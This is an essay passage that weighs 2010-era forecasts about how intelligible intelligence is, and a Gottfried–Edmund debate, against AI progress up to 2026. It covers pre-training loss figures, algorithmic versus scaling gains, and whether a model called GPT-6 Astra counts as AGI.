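Salamon and colleagues drew more conclusions from a similar quantity, how intelligible intelligence is. If intelligence is highly intelligible, they expected human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. Superhuman AIs would then be much better than people at designing AI, so growth past the human level might be sudden. People might also understand the designs well enough to build demonstrably safe AIs. If intelligence is not very intelligible, they expected gradual progress with black-box technology that would be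 too complicated for proofs or advance control.

These forecasts were about human-level AI, so anyone who thinks it hasn't arrived can consider the test unfinished. Events up to December 2026 match neither list.

There has been plenty of warning. In November 2025 Patel told Sutskever how normal the "slow takeoff" felt, even with AI investment at around 1% of GDP. Still, outsiders hear about some advances late, because companies use models internally before they release anything comparable. Particular abilities are also hard to predict from general progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's main measure of training progress.

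AI capabilities have been growing faster, but without a sudden jump. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. Growth sped up around April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length.

AI systems now help build their successors, as the 2010 paper expected AI with an intelligible design to do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evidence is hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative.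 Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that today's AI cannot design its own successor without help. Epoch's tests of whether models can invent training methods also suggest this.

The forecast of transparent designs has been the least accurate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measurements that could support shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as one in which companies would commit not to pass certain limits until they could better understand and monitor their AI. Companies that could prove their designs safe would have much less need for such limits.

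The first forecast, about a breakthrough, is the hardest to score. Pachocki writes that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a network to predict a very large body of data. A simple, general process seems to fit the intelligible case, but the later stages of training look more like an accumulation of special cases. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams that keep producing new practice environments for reinforcement learning, often with the model's upcoming tests in mind. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments.

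In their 2010 paper, Salamon and colleagues put the simplicity of the method and the transparency of the result on a single scale. They therefore made no forecast for the combination that occurred in neural networks, which have legible training code but illegible weights.

The paper predicted that if AI came through neuroscience and people could understand how intelligence works, researchers would build brain-inspired AI before they could emulate a whole brain. This forecast remains untested because today's leading systems draw little on recent neuroscience, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain or built an AGI from the brain's learning algorithm.

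### How much of the progress came from ideas

Edmund expects AGI to come from scaling, with some technical breakthroughs "around the margins". In December 2026 Anthropic published figures suggesting that technical advances have played a larger part than this. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed Chinese-language account of Kaplan's article, reports that Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. That limit is only about 2.6 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

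The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more computing power. The limit also applies to a single training run, not to all of a company's research. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need large amounts for experiments and for generating training data. A company could therefore use a huge amount of computing power to discover a method whose final training run needs little.

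Kaplan and Pachocki both published their companies' pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text or code before any reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, for example, the loss is

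(0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04

Lower is better. The table sets OpenAI's losses, which it measured on its own code, beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their losses are almost the same as GPT-4o's, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, which was mainly a larger model, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. So for a time, a new way of training raised scores more than a larger network did. But reinforcement learning also takes enormous computation, and OpenAI scaled it up too. Sutskever had seen reports that companies were using more computation for it than for pre-training.

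Pre-training then began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss graph may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. If the acceleration is real, it could reflect more computation, better methods or both. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training computation, which would help to separate these causes.

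Even with that graph, the two would be hard to separate completely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example about mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. The design might make small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones 4 times as efficient. If a company adopts it and then scales up, the gain grows from 1.1 to 4 without any new ideas. Whether the extra gain is credited to the algorithm or to the scale depends partly on how one chooses to count it.

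### Whether many improvements make a breakthrough

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that people overstate how much learning algorithms have improved. He thinks the Transformer, which replaced an older kind of network in 2017 and 2018, was a very important idea. By his estimate, all later changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, though he included better use of hardware.

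Byrnes tests his estimate on nanochat, a program of Karpathy's that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to run, whereas GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better-tuned code) × 8 (better data) = 600

He presents these factors as guesses and says he has no experience of training language models. If they are about right, choosing better training text contributed the most. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat uses carefully selected educational material. Careful selection makes training far cheaper, but it is hardly a discovery about the nature of intelligence.

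Amodei wrote that AI companies regularly find improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. Thirteen 1.2-times improvements together make training a little more than 10 times as efficient, so they save a company about as much money as a single 10-times improvement. But studying all thirteen would teach someone much less about why learning works than studying one deep principle.

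Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't settle the argument in Gottfried's favour, though it does count against any version of scaled learning that mainly credits larger training runs. Gottfried wants an explanation of how people generalise from so little, and a model can become much cheaper to train without anyone finding one. The improvements that outsiders know about fit Edmund's description better, since they are changes to large networks that still learn by gradient descent. Edmund was wrong mainly about how much such changes would matter.

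The hidden improvements could be different. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That information might be a long list of small adjustments, or it might include an idea that Gottfried would recognise as the missing piece.

One can also argue from history that the breakthrough has already happened. Some of Byrnes's critics say deep learning is the simple core of intelligence he is still looking for. People invented its main parts, such as layered networks, gradient descent and the Transformer. Pachocki's description of a simple process that produces intelligence supports this view. On this reading, Gottfried was right that AGI would need a deep idea, and wrong only in thinking researchers didn't have it yet. But researchers did not find the idea by deciphering the genome, and it still lacks the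 kind of theory Gottfried wants.

### If AGI has already arrived

The simplest way to test the dialogue's conclusions would be to look at how someone built AGI, and both Brockman and Huang think OpenAI has done so with GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web (2026), Huang also wrote, in a reply to the head of the company that built the data centre, that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang had said in March that AGI had already been achieved.

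AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Astra's results were uneven, with 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating tasks. It had not taken some of the other proposed tests. AGI Society also points to a separate OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, which produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that mathematicians found so hard to read. Even if one system can do mathematics research and another can run an office, neither is necessarily general.

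The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that there may never be a single test of AGI, because of what the word "general" means. In Musser's article, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, says Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a strange objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, which requires only that a machine do what people can. The second is closer to Gottfried's position. It would be easier to assess if Goertzel had named a task that requires the spark, especially now that AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for years.

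Blaise Agüera y Arcas explains in the same article why scaled learning might have been enough. Language models, like chess programs, train on one narrow task, but predicting the next word rewards a model for learning about almost anything people write about. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities. If this is right, Edmund's route works because next-word prediction rewards such broad learning, and the learning algorithm need not resemble the brain's. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, which suggests that human intelligence is organised differently.

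If Astra is AGI, Gottfried's conclusion is false, unless he counts the invention of deep learning as the breakthrough. Edmund's conclusion looks right, although large models could be one of several workable routes to AGI rather than a requirement for it. If Astra is not AGI, either conclusion could still be true, and how plausible each one is depends largely on what researchers think is missing.

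### What might still be missing

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest with little risk because they had a recipe that reliably improved with more data and computing power. But the supply of data is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore expected a return to research, "just with big computers". He said this in November 2025, shortly before OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster.

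That acceleration doesn't clearly refute him. He had allowed for a different pre-training recipe, so if the improvement came from better methods, it is an example of the research he had in mind. The improvement would count against him more if it came mostly from larger training runs.

One of Sutskever's examples is the value function, a part of a learning system that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may work through thousands of steps and learn nothing until it gets a score for its solution. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever suspects that emotions do a similar job for people. He had read about a man whose brain damage removed his emotions. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial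 decisions.

Sutskever thinks emotions might be simple enough for people to map out, which would make one inherited part of human intelligence legible. But he also thinks a value function only speeds up learning that could happen without it. He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. So an important part of the brain's design could be easy to understand without being the part that AI lacks.

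Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is harder to place on either creature's side. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use growing computing power usually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Edmund would agree with that, but in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at only about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complicated than any agent that an agent's picture of it will always need updating. A model with fixed weights can't make those updates, however much it learned beforehand.

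A known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported that ordinary networks gradually become worse at learning anything new, and that they could prevent this with a small change, regularly resetting a few little-used units to random values. But losing the ability to learn is a different problem from losing old skills, so the result doesn't yet prove that these ideas cure forgetting. If a few changes this small were enough to build AGI, it would be very hard to say whether Gottfried or Edmund was right, because AGI would have needed new ideas about learning, but engineers would have added them to large networks trained by gradient descent.

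Byrnes expects a larger change, in which a future kind of AI replaces language models, doesn't depend on training data for its abilities and needs very little computation to get from random weights to AGI. He also expects the shift to superintelligence to be sudden. He argues that researchers tend to get close to a new approach's limits quickly, so few slow improvements would remain once they had the right algorithm. He cites the modest gains since the Transformer as an example. This is close to the intelligible future of the 2010 paper, in which years of progress with other methods might give little warning of the one that mattered.

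Byrnes wrote that in February 2026 and called the history of language models fairly weak evidence either way. Kaplan's account, ten months later, makes that evidence weaker. If algorithmic progress accounted for most of Anthropic's gains, and much of that progress came from the learning algorithm itself, then researchers were still finding big improvements nearly a decade after the Transformer. A new approach might also need years of refinement, which would give scaled learning more time to reach AGI first. But if the gains came mainly from data and from training models to reason, which Byrnes counts separately, his argument would still hold. Anthropic has not published how much each source contributed.
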